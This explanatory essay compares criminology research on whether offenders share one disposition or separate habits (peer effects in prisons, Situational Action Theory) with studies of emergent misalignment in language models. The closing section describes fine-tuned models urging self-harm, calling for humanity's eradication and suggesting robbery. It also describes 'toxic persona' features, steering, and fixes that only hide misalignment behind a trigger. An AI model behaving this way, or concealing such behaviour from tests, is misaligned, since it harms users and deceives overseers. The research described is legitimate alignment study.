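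Peers may pass on knowledge that makes a familiar crime more rewarding. A tip about selling stolen goods is useful to someone who already burgles but may not be enough to make a shoplifter start burgling. Peers may also reinforce addiction, which could explain some of the effect on misdemeanour drug crime. In day programmes, where 94 per cent of participants were in their home county, reinforcement was especially large for car theft, robbery, felony drug crime and aggravated assault. Car thieves and drug dealers need buyers, and people who live near each other can stay in touch after release.

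Charges are an imperfect measure of crime. If peers teach each other how to avoid arrest, the results understate peer influence. Charges could also rise without any increase in crime if custody makes people bolder and easier to catch.

### First-time prisoners in Denmark

Damm and Gorinas (2016), in *Prison as a Criminal School*, used a similar method with Danish registers covering the whole prison population. They followed people aged 18 to 21 who were in prison for the first time. This makes it easier to isolate what people learn there, since no earlier stay could have influenced them.

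They tested two explanations of reinforcement. The first is that living with other thieves strengthens a person's identity as a thief. If so, reinforcement should occur for every kind of crime. The second is that inmates exchange knowledge and contacts or plan crimes together. If so, reinforcement should occur only for crimes that require skill, planning or contacts, or that work better in a group.

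The results supported the second explanation. Reinforcement appeared for drug crime, for theft, burglary and dealing in stolen goods, for vandalism and arson, and for threats. It did not appear for violent, sexual or weapons offences, which people more often commit alone and impulsively. But vandalism and threats require little skill, so they fit the explanation only because it also covers crimes that work better in groups.

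The effects were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the relevant offenders raised the chance of committing the same kind of crime again within a year by 1 or 2 per cent. Convictions also miss many crimes, because Danish police solved only about a fifth of those reported between 1986 and 1999.

In the version published in 2020, Damm and Gorinas again found no evidence that inmates took up new kinds of crime. They also found that violent offenders, including people convicted of sexual offences and robbery, were less likely to repeat their crimes after living with others convicted of the same kind of crime. In Florida, exposure to such peers seemed to reinforce aggravated assault and sexual offences. The Danish prisoners were older than those in Florida and in prison for the first time, but neither difference clearly explains why the effect would reverse. The evidence for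 reinforcement is therefore more consistent for drug crime and burglary than for violence.

Closer contact may still widen the range of crimes people commit. According to Johnsen and Khoury, Philippe's 2024 study of French prisons found that an additional cellmate serving time for drug or property crime made a person more likely to commit that type of crime later, whether or not they had committed it before. A cellmate is harder to avoid than someone elsewhere in the building, so facility-wide averages may understate how much prisoners introduce each other to new crimes.

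### The spread of attitudes

Stevenson (2017), in *Breaking Bad*, examined whether young people in custody acquire something more general than experience of particular crimes. Her tests, also on juveniles in Florida, compared three explanations of peer influence:

- Skill transfer: experienced peers teach others how to commit crimes, so peers with long records should have the most influence.
- New networks: people who meet in custody commit crimes together afterwards, so peers should matter most when they live close enough to meet again.
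- Social contagion: aggression and favourable attitudes to crime spread between peers. In this case, a peer's character could matter even if that peer had little criminal experience.

Stevenson relied on chance differences between small groups who were in the same facility at different times. In a small group, a few unusually aggressive members make a noticeable difference. She found that exposure to highly aggressive peers from unstable homes increased crime after release, as well as crime-oriented attitudes and behaviour. The effect remained after she allowed for the peers' criminal experience and gang membership. It also appeared in settings where the young people were unlikely to meet again.

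In an earlier working paper, Stevenson found that exposure to peers from unstable or abusive homes in residential facilities increased aggression, anti-societal attitudes and impulsivity, which is close to low self-control. Stevenson also found evidence of new networks in alternative schools for delinquents, where peers with long records or gang connections affected a student's later crime only if they lived in the same city as the student.

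Stevenson checked whether high-risk youths simply arrived together. One difficulty is that nobody counts as their own peer. In a group of one high-risk and nine low-risk members, the high-risk member has only low-risk peers, while each of the others has one high-risk peer. This makes high-risk youths appear to have lower-risk peers, which could hide a tendency for them to arrive at the same time. Stevenson developed a method that removes this distortion and found no sign of such clustering after allowing for facility and date of release.

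Her findings are the most direct evidence here that custody can create a general disposition. Aggression and impulsivity could affect fights, thefts and drug use, while a tip about burglary is useful mainly for burglary. But the reported effect is on the amount of crime, so it remains unproven that the new attitudes made anyone more versatile.

### Whether the findings conflict

Bayer and colleagues examined peers' records of particular crimes and counted new charges for those same crimes. Stevenson examined peers' backgrounds and aggression, and measured later attitudes and crime in general. Both could be right, since the same peer might share knowledge of burglary and also pick fights. Bayer and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they could not have detected much of what Stevenson found.

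The findings on criminal experience are harder to reconcile. In Johnsen and Khoury's summary of Stevenson's results, when young people went home to places far apart, only their peers' crime-related traits mattered. Yet Bayer and colleagues found reinforcement in residential facilities too, where only 27 per cent of people were in their home county. One possible explanation is that peers' experience matters only when it matches a person's own. A measure of peers' total experience would group burglars who live with burglars together with burglars who live with car thieves, so it would understate any influence that works only between similar offenders.

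The full Florida results are consistent with this explanation. Once the model included the kinds of crime in peers' records, peers' average number of felony charges did not significantly increase any of the ten kinds of reoffending. Two of the three significant cross-effects linked peers with drug or weapons records to more aggravated assault, which weakly suggests the contagion that Stevenson found. This may be a coincidence, since there were 90 such effects in total.

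In Norwegian prisons, peers' general criminal experience can affect reoffending. Johnsen and Khoury analysed about 141,000 prison stays and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in peers' past arrests increased the number of new charges over five years by 6 per cent. Two people whose stays in the same prison overlapped were also 38 per cent more likely to commit a crime together later than similar pairs who had just missed each other. Norwegian prisoners often serve their sentences near home, which makes it easier to keep in touch. But the reoffending figures measure whether and how often people reoffended, not how many kinds of crime they committed.

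The studies suggest that custody strengthens existing habits in some kinds of crime and may also make young people more aggressive and impulsive. The first effect has better evidence, because two studies in different countries found it using separate outcomes for different crimes. The evidence for the second comes from a single author's work, though it shows people's attitudes more directly.

### Where a disposition comes from and whether it exists

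If Stevenson is right, a teenager's companions can change his impulsivity within months. This is hard to reconcile with Gottfredson and Hirschi's view that self-control is very hard to change after early childhood. But it does not contradict their claim that impulsive people tend to commit many kinds of crime. A teenager who became impulsive in custody may steal and fight for the same reason as one who has been impulsive since he was six.

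Even if the environment caused a pattern of behaviour, a disposition may now sustain it, just as a person who learned a language from neighbours can still speak it after moving away. A person who is impulsive after release may also not have been impulsive as a teenager before custody.

To find out what sustains an offender's crimes now, researchers would have to observe him away from the people who influenced him. If he moves to a town where he knows nobody and his offending falls at once, his companions were probably sustaining it. If it continues, he has probably brought either a set of habits or a general disposition with him. A treatment that reduced impulsivity could help distinguish the two. If a general disposition is responsible, all his types of offending should decline together, whereas separate habits could persist or fade independently, even if he learned them all in the same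 place. Researchers face the same problem with a language model, because tracing its misbehaviour to training does not show whether one disposition or many separate habits now produce it.

Calling the tendency a "disposition" also implies that it lasts, but the evidence for that is thin. Bayer and colleagues and Stevenson followed people for only about a year after release. In Norway, peers' experience raised the chance of a new charge by 3.2 per cent within one year of entering prison but by only 1.5 per cent within five years. When Johnsen and Khoury looked at each year separately, the effect was statistically significant only in the first two. They attribute the decline to former inmates forming new connections, which would mean that much of the effect depended on contact with old ones. But an acquired disposition that gradually wore off would produce the same decline. The median Norwegian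 stay was also only a month, so longer periods in custody could leave more lasting changes.

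## Criminogenic settings and the people in them

Custody can change people, but whether they offend later also depends on where they are and who is with them. An evening outside a row of shops may lead one teenager to steal and have no effect on another. According to Situational Action Theory, which the criminologist Per-Olof Wikström proposed in 2004, this combination of person and setting causes crime.

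### From temptation to crime

The theory defines a crime as an action that breaks a rule of conduct stated in law, and it explains crimes in the same way as other breaches of moral rules. The Centre for Analytic Criminology's *Situational Action Theory*, a summary from the University of Cambridge, sets out the process in steps:

1. Something in the setting motivates the person. It may be a temptation, such as a chance to get something they want, or a provocation, such as an insult.
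2. The person's own morals and the moral norms of the setting filter the responses that come to mind. If crime is not among them, no crime happens, and the person has not had to resist anything.
3. If crime does come to mind, the person chooses. People tend to choose by habit in familiar circumstances or under strong emotion, and to deliberate in unfamiliar circumstances or when the rules conflict.
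4. Controls can affect the outcome only if the person deliberates. Self-control matters when the person's morals oppose the crime but the setting encourages it. Deterrence matters when the person's morals allow the crime but the setting discourages it.

Suppose four girls each come across an unlocked bicycle. The first never thinks of taking it. The second believes stealing is wrong, but her friends urge her on, so the outcome depends on her self-control. The third sees nothing wrong with stealing but notices a shopkeeper watching, so the outcome depends on whether his presence deters her. The fourth also sees nothing wrong with stealing, her friends approve, and she takes the bicycle almost without thinking.

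Situational action theory defines self-control more narrowly than Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory does, as the ability to follow one's own morals under outside pressure. Self-control in this sense cannot stop a person who finds stealing acceptable from stealing, so situational action theory includes both morals and self-control in its idea of propensity.

An opportunity account would treat the four situations as much more alike, because the bicycle is a suitable target in each and only the shopkeeper protects it. In Situational Action Theory, the setting also supplies norms, so friends who disapprove of theft make the setting less criminogenic even if the bicycle is just as easy to take. In *Activity Fields and the Dynamics of Crime*, Wikström, Ceccato and colleagues (2009) object that routine activity theory lists the conditions for a crime without explaining how those conditions lead a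 person to act. They also expect some people to be practically immune to criminogenic settings, whereas Osgood and colleagues assumed that most people would give in occasionally.

### Recording where people were

Researchers designed the Peterborough Adolescent and Young Adult Development Study to test the theory. They randomly selected 991 children from one school year in the English city of Peterborough, and the parents of 716 agreed to take part. They interviewed the young people every year from 2004 to 2008, covering ages 13 to 17, and 97 per cent were still taking part at the end.

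In each interview, a researcher helped the participant complete a space-time budget, an hour-by-hour record of four recent days covering a Friday, a Saturday and two other weekdays. For each hour, they recorded where the participant was, who was with them, what they were mainly doing and whether they committed a crime. An entry might place someone on a street corner at seven on Friday evening, talking to two friends with no adult in charge. Interviewers used memorable weather and television programmes as prompts.

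The locations were precise enough to place each hour in one of 518 small areas with about 300 residents each. A separate postal survey asked 6,615 adults about these areas, including whether neighbours trusted each other and would step in if children sprayed graffiti. The researchers used the answers to measure collective efficacy, so they could distinguish an hour with friends in a closely watched street from an hour with the same friends where residents rarely intervened.

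The measure of propensity combined two questionnaires. In the first, participants said how wrong it would be for someone their age to do each of 16 things, from cycling through a red light to robbing another young person. The second contained eight statements about self-control, such as "I lose my temper pretty easily".

The measure of exposure avoids circular reasoning because it comes from people's movements and their neighbours' answers, not from the crimes themselves. The measure of propensity is less independent of the crimes, since a boy who has already shoplifted may excuse himself by saying that shoplifting is only a little wrong. The researchers measured morals and crime in the same annual interviews, so they could not always tell which came first.

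Participants described 141 crimes in their space-time budgets. About half were violent, 31 per cent were vandalism, 14 per cent were theft and the rest were driving offences. The reports seem reasonably accurate, since areas where participants reported more crimes also tended to have more police-recorded crimes by people of the same ages (a correlation of 0.57). But only 74 participants reported any crime, so conclusions about particular groups are based on few events.

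### Crime by propensity and exposure

The simplest test compares the hours young people spent with peers and without adult supervision to the rest of their waking hours. In the table, high propensity means a score at least one standard deviation above average, and low propensity means a score at least one below.

| Propensity | Share of waking time unsupervised with peers | Crimes per 1,000 other hours | Crimes per 1,000 unsupervised hours with peers |
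|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 14.4% | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| High | 20.9% | 0.9 | 8.4 |

People with high propensity reported 7.5 more crimes per 1,000 hours when they were unsupervised with peers, while those with medium propensity reported only 1.5 more. For people with high propensity, the rate reached 9.0 crimes per 1,000 hours in areas with poor collective efficacy and 11.3 in areas with many pubs and nightclubs. Only one person with low propensity reported a crime in any setting.

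This interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, is clear when measured as a difference in the number of crimes but almost disappears when measured as a ratio. Unsupervised time with peers was associated with about 8.5 times the usual crime rate for people with medium propensity and 9.3 times for people with high propensity, and rounding such small rates could explain the gap. People with high propensity committed many more additional crimes mainly because their usual rate was higher.

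The simple model at the start of the discussion, in which the rate of crime equals propensity multiplied by opportunity, predicts a nearly constant ratio. The results therefore support the view that person and setting combine to produce crime, but they do not show that moral perception links the two. An opportunity theorist could also explain the results by saying that unsupervised teenagers have more unguarded targets and that those with high propensity take advantage of more of them.

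The zeros are also weaker evidence that some people are immune than they appear. Young people with low propensity spent only about 3,000 of the recorded hours unsupervised with peers. If their true rate in those hours was 0.2 crimes per 1,000, the expected count would be less than one crime. The study therefore cannot distinguish people whom these settings never affect from people whose tiny risk rises ninefold.

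### Predicting crime hour by hour

Wikström, Mann and Hardie (2018), in *Young people’s differential vulnerability to criminogenic exposure*, analysed 190,508 waking hours from the same study, of which 125 contained a crime. They used an artificial neural network, a flexible statistical model, to estimate the chance of a crime in each hour. They fitted it to half the data and tested its predictions on the other half.

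The researchers added possible causes one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the predictions most. Propensity came first and had most of the predictive power, followed by the absence of supervision. Once they had included the other features of the person and setting, adding the day of the week and the time of day made the predictions worse. Friday evenings may therefore be risky mainly because of where young people spend them and with whom.

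Wikström and colleagues then defined a criminogenic setting more strictly, as unsupervised, unstructured time with peers, either in an area with poor collective efficacy or in a city or local centre. The estimated chance of crime was higher in these settings than in others, by roughly the same ratio at different levels of propensity. They count this as an interaction, because if the effects of propensity and setting simply added together, the difference would be constant rather than the ratio.

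Critics might suspect that the interaction is a floor effect, appearing only because most people already commit close to zero crimes and cannot commit fewer. The researchers answer that their network avoids this problem because it estimates the chance of a yes-or-no event in each hour. Their answer supports the statistical method but does not rule out a simple opportunity account.

They also acknowledge that the analysis did not examine how people perceive and choose crime. Earlier Peterborough research came closer to doing so by randomly varying the provocation and supervision in fictional scenarios. Young people with high propensity were more likely to choose a violent response, especially when the provocation was mild. But their choices between responses do not show whether they would have thought of violence without being asked.

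The best-known practical result of the 2018 analysis compares two hypothetical changes, each of one standard deviation:

| Change | Crimes per 1,000 waking hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | |
| Lower everyone's propensity | 0.23 | 62.9% |
| Lower everyone's exposure | 0.53 | 14.5% |

These figures suggest that lowering propensity would prevent over four times as much crime, but they don't account for how hard that would be, because a standard deviation only measures how much people differ. Moving a youth club's closing time may be much easier than changing the morals of every teenager in a city. Wikström and colleagues say that their findings do not identify the most effective policies.

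The modelled 14.5 per cent is not the total contribution of settings to crime, because a larger change in exposure would give a different figure. Assuming that unsupervised hours with peers were riskier only because of the setting, the 2009 results imply that total crime would fall by more than half if those hours became no riskier than each group's other hours. Supervising every teenager at all times is not a realistic proposal, so this calculation illustrates the contribution of settings rather than the likely effect of a policy.

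The comparison also depends on what counts as exposure. In *Social Disadvantage and Crime*, Wikström and Treiber (2016) measured exposure by friends' offending as well as the time participants spent in criminogenic settings. They used yearly questionnaires, which covered far more crimes than the space-time budgets. The fifth of participants with the highest propensity committed 64 per cent of all reported crimes, while the fifth with the highest exposure committed 69 per cent. The fifths with the lowest propensity and the lowest exposure committed 1.1 and 1.5 per cent, respectively.

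By this measure, exposure separates frequent offenders from others as sharply as propensity does. But friends' offending is an ambiguous sign of exposure, since a teenager may choose delinquent friends because of his own propensity. Participants also reported their friends' behaviour themselves, and frequent offenders may have assumed that their friends offended often too.

### Why "trait or situation?" has no single percentage

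When two causes work only in combination, neither has a fixed share of the result. The following example assumes that exposure matters only for people with high propensity. The figures are average crimes per person per year.

| | Rarely in criminogenic settings | Often in criminogenic settings |
|---|---|---|
| Low propensity | 1 | 1 |
| High propensity | 1 | 9 |

People with high propensity who are often in criminogenic settings commit eight more crimes a year than anyone else. All eight would disappear if either their propensity fell or they stayed away from these settings. Propensity and exposure are therefore each responsible for 100 per cent of the extra crime. The shares add up to 200 per cent because each extra crime needed both causes.

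Researchers often ask instead how much of the variance between people each cause explains. That share depends on how common each cause is, even if everyone responds to settings in exactly the same way. Imagine two towns where propensity and exposure are unrelated and the rates in the table apply:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People with high propensity | 10% | 90% |
| People often in criminogenic settings | 90% | 10% |
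| Variance that propensity alone explains | 89% | 1% |
| Variance that exposure alone explains | 1% | 89% |
| Variance that only the combination explains | 10% | 10% |

In Town A, almost everyone is often in criminogenic settings, so high propensity usually leads to crime. People with high propensity average 8.2 crimes a year and the rest average 1. Few of the people who are often in these settings have a high propensity, so they average only 1.8 crimes, and exposure seems to matter little. In Town B, high propensity is common and frequent exposure is rare, so the pattern is reversed. A researcher studying Town A would conclude that crime comes from traits, and one studying Town B that it comes from situations, although the crime rate for each combination of propensity and exposure is the same in both towns.

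Wikström and Treiber found that propensity and exposure together explained 55.6 per cent of the variance in how often Peterborough teenagers offended during the years studied. This figure cannot be divided uniquely between propensity and exposure, partly because the two are correlated. In the 2009 analysis, young people with higher propensity tended to spend more time unsupervised with peers (a correlation of 0.48).

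The division between person and setting is even less clear over a lifetime. According to the Centre for Analytic Criminology, people develop their morals and self-control in response to the settings they spend time in. A trait that explains a crime at 17 may therefore partly reflect the settings the person was in at 12. Researchers can answer only more specific questions, such as how much crime a particular change would prevent among particular people.

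### Tests outside Peterborough

Many other researchers have tested the theory, with generally favourable results. Hardie and Rose (2025), in *What next for tests of the situational model of Situational Action Theory*, reviewed 37 studies published between 2016 and 2020, which tested 51 interactions. They counted 35 as fully supporting the theory, including 13 of the 15 between propensity and exposure. Hardie also worked on the Peterborough analyses, so the review is not entirely independent. It also counts favourable results without comparing effect sizes.

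Support for the theory varied greatly with the statistical method. Of the 39 interactions that researchers tested with linear models, or with other models whose results they converted into differences, 33 fully supported the theory. Only 2 of the remaining 12 did. Hardie and Rose suggest that non-linear models often miss interactions, and recommend using several methods on the same data.

The Peterborough rates suggest another explanation. Common non-linear models for counts of crimes test whether exposure multiplies the rate by a larger factor for some people than for others. The factors here are 8.5 and 9.3, so such a model would show almost no interaction, but a linear model would show a large one because the increases are 1.5 and 7.5 crimes. Both models would describe the data correctly. The difference in crimes is more useful for deciding where extra supervision would prevent the most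 crime, while the ratio is a better test of whether some people respond to settings differently.

Hardie and Rose also note that most studies do not record whether crimes happen in criminogenic settings. A questionnaire may show that impulsive teenagers who often go out commit many crimes, but some of those crimes could take place at home or at school. Only four of the studies used space-time budgets to connect people, places and behaviour. Others used hypothetical scenarios, which let researchers control the setting but measure what people say they would do.

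Few studies measure the theory's concepts accurately. Many use a self-control scale designed for Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory. Some treat the morals of a person's best friend as a measure of the setting, although that friend may not have been there. These weaknesses could hide a real interaction, but they also make a favourable result weaker evidence for the theory's account of moral perception.

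The relationship between morals and self-control is especially hard to test. Only 7 of the 14 interactions between them in the review had full support. In 2009, Wikström and colleagues reported that self-control matters only when a person's morals are weak. But *Explaining Chinese Delinquency*, a study of 2,498 middle-school students in Guizhou province, found that self-control reduced delinquency more among students with stronger morals.

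Situational Action Theory can accommodate both findings. People with very strong morals may never consider a crime, while people who accept crime have no moral objection that self-control could help them act on. Self-control should matter most somewhere between these extremes, so the direction of the result depends on which part of that range a sample covers. Unless researchers specify the range in advance, almost any result could count as support for the theory.

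*Crime propensity and lifestyle risk* (Hirtenlehner and Meško, 2025) examines how the importance of criminogenic exposure depends on morals and self-control together. This comes closer to testing the full theory than examining any two of these factors alone. A combined propensity score does not distinguish a teenager with strong morals and weak self-control from one with weak morals and strong self-control. According to the theory, the two should respond differently to friends who encourage theft, because the first would need self-control to resist, while the second might not object to theft at all.

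The interaction between propensity and exposure may not appear in every country. Xun, Roman and colleagues, in *Morality–Environment Interactions and Youth Crime*, compared 588 adolescents in China with 716 in the UK at ages 14, 15 and 16. Their test included morals but not self-control. In the UK, weaker morals and greater exposure each predicted more delinquency, and the combination increased it further. In China, both had weaker and less consistent effects, and the interaction was not statistically significant at any of the three ages.

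Xun and colleagues suggest that studying for exams may have limited Chinese teenagers' unsupervised time with peers, especially at 15. If few teenagers are often in criminogenic settings, a study has little chance of detecting how those settings affect people with weak morals. A significant result in one country but not in another also does not prove that the true effects differ. The Chinese results may reflect differences in teenagers' lives, limited data or a real limit to the theory.

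The Guizhou study is a more direct challenge, because it found the opposite of the predicted interaction. As exposure to risk increased, the effect of propensity on delinquency became smaller. Hardie and Rose describe a similar result from Russia and Ukraine, where the moral climate of a neighbourhood had a stronger influence on people with lower propensity. One possible explanation is that some settings put so much pressure on people that even those with strong morals break rules, so propensity makes less difference there.

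### From the amount of crime to the mix

The Peterborough results concern how much crime people committed, not how varied it was. In Hardie and Rose's review, 17 of the 37 studies measured either the total number of crimes or the number of different types each person reported. Neither measure shows whether the mix of crimes changes when the amount of crime stays the same.

Situational Action Theory nevertheless suggests how versatility could arise. If the theory is right, people commit the crimes that they find acceptable and that their settings prompt. Someone who accepts both theft and fighting, but spends time only in places where fights start, may have a record only of assaults. Someone in the same places who finds fighting wrong may have no record. To be versatile, an offender would have to find several kinds of crime acceptable and spend time in settings that prompt them.

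The usual measure of propensity hides this possibility because it combines people's opinions about different acts. A teenager who accepts fighting but condemns theft can have the same score as one who accepts theft but condemns fighting. The review also found that studies of more widely accepted behaviour, such as digital piracy and cyberbullying, found either no interaction or one in the opposite direction. Separate moral scores for theft, violence and vandalism could show whether people's opinions about each act predict the mix of crimes they commit.

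The existing space-time budgets contain too few crimes to answer this question well. The 74 people who reported any crime averaged fewer than two each, and only about 20 of the 141 crimes were thefts. The yearly questionnaires are more promising because they cover nine types of crime and 27 participants each reported more than 100 acts. Researchers could calculate diversity indices from these answers, correct them for the number of crimes, and test whether people who spend time in more varied settings commit a wider range of crimes.

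Longer space-time budgets from frequent offenders would allow a stronger test, since researchers could compare the mix of crimes one person commits in different places. If a person both steals and fights when unsupervised with friends, but rarely does either elsewhere, that setting probably contributes to the person's versatility. If the person steals in shops and fights outside bars, moving between settings better explains the versatility. If two people in the same places commit different crimes, and their earlier opinions about theft and violence predict which, their morals probably influence which of the available crimes they commit.

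Experiments could then change people's morals and their settings separately. Persuading teenagers that fighting is wrong, without changing their views on theft, should reduce their fights in many settings but leave their thefts largely unchanged. Better supervision of one shopping centre should reduce whichever crimes the lack of supervision had encouraged there, even if the teenagers' morals stayed the same.

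## Language models: one persona or shared training data

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing (pre-training), then teach it to answer questions as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve the model at one job. Unlike a teenager, a model can be copied, so researchers can fine-tune each copy on different examples and compare the results.

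Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area sometimes makes it behave harmfully in many others, which is called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the examples give the model a new persona, a consistent character that its answers express. Another is that the same data changes many separate behaviors at once.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list some of the harmful answers, including telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing that humanity should be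 eradicated.

The flaws in the code caused the change, rather than training on code in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with the same data and had an AI judge score each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4o averaged 93 before fine-tuning, 68 after training on insecure code and 96 after training on secure code.

A young man in custody who takes up burglary, fighting and drug dealing may have met people who practised all three. The training data for GPT-4o, however, contained only one kind of misbehaviour and no examples of recommending violence. An explanation based on separate habits therefore has to account for how a habit can spread to subjects that the examples never covered.

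### Three explanations and their predictions

- Separate habits: training changes many kinds of answer at once, each to a different degree, depending on how closely the question resembles the training examples. Nothing general connects the habits afterwards.
- One disposition: the examples create or strengthen a single tendency, such as a malicious persona, and this tendency produces all the misbehaviour.
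- Cues: the model learns to misbehave when something in the prompt, such as code-like formatting, resembles its training, and behaves normally otherwise.

| Test | Separate habits | One disposition | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on good examples from one area | Mainly that area improves | All areas improve together | Answers improve mainly where the same cues appear |
| Weaken one internal feature | Few kinds of misbehaviour decline | All kinds decline | The effect depends on whether the cue is present |
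| Ask about subjects unlike the training data | Misbehaviour fades | Misbehaviour continues | The cue matters more than the subject |
| Compare models trained on different bad data | The mix of misbehaviour differs | The mix is similar | The cues differ, while the mix may not |

These explanations may apply together in real models, since a cue could bring out a persona. According to Domingues and colleagues, for example, some countermeasures only hide emergent misalignment, so a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a particular trigger appears.

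### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A passing situation, such as an evening outside the shops, may tempt a teenager to offend and leave him much the same person the next day. The closest equivalent for a language model is the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which determine all its later answers, so it is more like upbringing, or a stay in custody that leaves someone more impulsive.

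Researchers can also avoid the selection problem that complicates almost every study of friends and risky places, where people choose their own exposure. With language models, researchers decide which copy is trained on which data. They can even train two copies on the same questions, with good answers for one and bad answers for the other. Comparing models that companies have already released introduces a different selection problem, because each company decides how thoroughly to train its models and against which behaviors.

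Language models learn from human writing, including fiction in which the same villain lies, steals and threatens people. A model may connect these behaviours because novelists do, whether or not they occur together in real people. A model that misbehaves in several ways is therefore poor evidence about why one person commits several kinds of crime.

### The argument for one persona

The best-developed case for one disposition comes from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, explain the spread of misbehaviour in three steps:

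1. During pre-training, the model learns to represent many characters, including malicious ones.
2. Bad advice and insecure code are more likely to come from a malicious character, so strengthening that character helps the model reproduce the fine-tuning examples.
3. The character is associated with many other behaviours, so strengthening it makes those more likely too.

Wang and colleagues first showed that the effect was not limited to insecure code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any area, but not on correct ones, caused misalignment, which they defined as malicious intent towards humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing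 a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a score for each, had the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A score carries much less information than a full written answer, so it is hard to see how it could teach a detailed new character. They suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had, which supports their first step. References to characters such as a "bad boy persona" also began to appear in some of these models' reasoning, although naming a character does not prove that it caused the answer.

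The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for the character inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents these activations as a combination of a few features, drawn in this case from a stock of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and people can often work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

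Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 features that had become more active. They then tested these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + α × d

Here h is the original list of activations, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the intervention. A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative one weakens it. Several of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly were connected with sarcasm. The researchers called the strongest feature the toxic persona. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

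The change in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model they compared from every aligned one. When they mixed good and bad examples, the feature became noticeably more active at 5 per cent bad data, but misaligned answers did not appear until the proportion reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. This fits the second step of the argument, because the character strengthens before the misbehaviour becomes visible.

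The effect of retraining is harder to explain by separate habits. Wang and colleagues retrained a model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Roughly 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, although it contained no code. If each kind of misbehaviour were an independent habit, the health advice should have done little to stop the model from recommending crime.

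On a wider set of tests, all the misbehaviours declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A general tendency to misbehave seems to have faded, while part of the original habit of writing insecure code survived. Similarly, in the survey of American school leavers, a general tendency towards deviance explained why behaviours went together but not why people persisted in a particular one.

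### Villains in the pre-training data

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used four models that anyone can download, because GPT-4o's internal workings are not public, and fine-tuned each one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers in 17 to 35 per cent of samples from Betley's eight questions, whereas models trained on good advice almost never did.

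The researchers selected 126 features whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, such as manipulation, mockery or attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Steering with 25 of them produced misaligned but coherent answers in models trained on good advice:

| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering one feature | Highest rate from harmful fine-tuning |
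|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% | 25% |

The 62 per cent came from steering with a feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with random features had almost no effect, so steering does not cause misalignment merely by disturbing the model. However, the researchers chose the steering strength, so the rate does not measure how much of the misbehaviour after ordinary fine-tuning is caused by this feature.

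Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most. Some features responded to stories about villains, and others to accounts of domination and coercion. Features connected with sarcasm responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject. The developers have not published their pre-training data, so the researchers searched a similar public collection. The results show what kind of writing activates the features but not which texts created them.

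When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on edited versions of the human-written documents, paired with suitable questions, misalignment never exceeded 4.6 per cent, and many of the answers were incoherent. They then had another AI model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised misalignment to 10.4 per cent in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0 per cent when the source documents were random. Training on documents about villains therefore seems not to be enough to cause much misalignment. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model has already learned to its role as an assistant, but they could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style caused the increase.

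### Similarity to the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models fine-tuned on harmful data misbehave less as questions become less like that data. If fine-tuning gave a model an evil character in the ordinary sense, its answers should be evil on most subjects. They tested 12 combinations of six models and four datasets (insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports).

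Li and colleagues measured similarity in the original model, before any harmful training. Each question produces a list of activations x, and μ is the average of these lists over the training questions. The distance between x and μ is 1 − cos(x, μ), which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. They calculated this distance for 822 questions from real users, then had an AI judge score how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were.

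Answers tended to be less evil when the questions were farther from the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the questions nearest the training data were not simply the ones that always attract bad answers. The relationship for individual questions is probably weaker than −0.73 suggests, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation.

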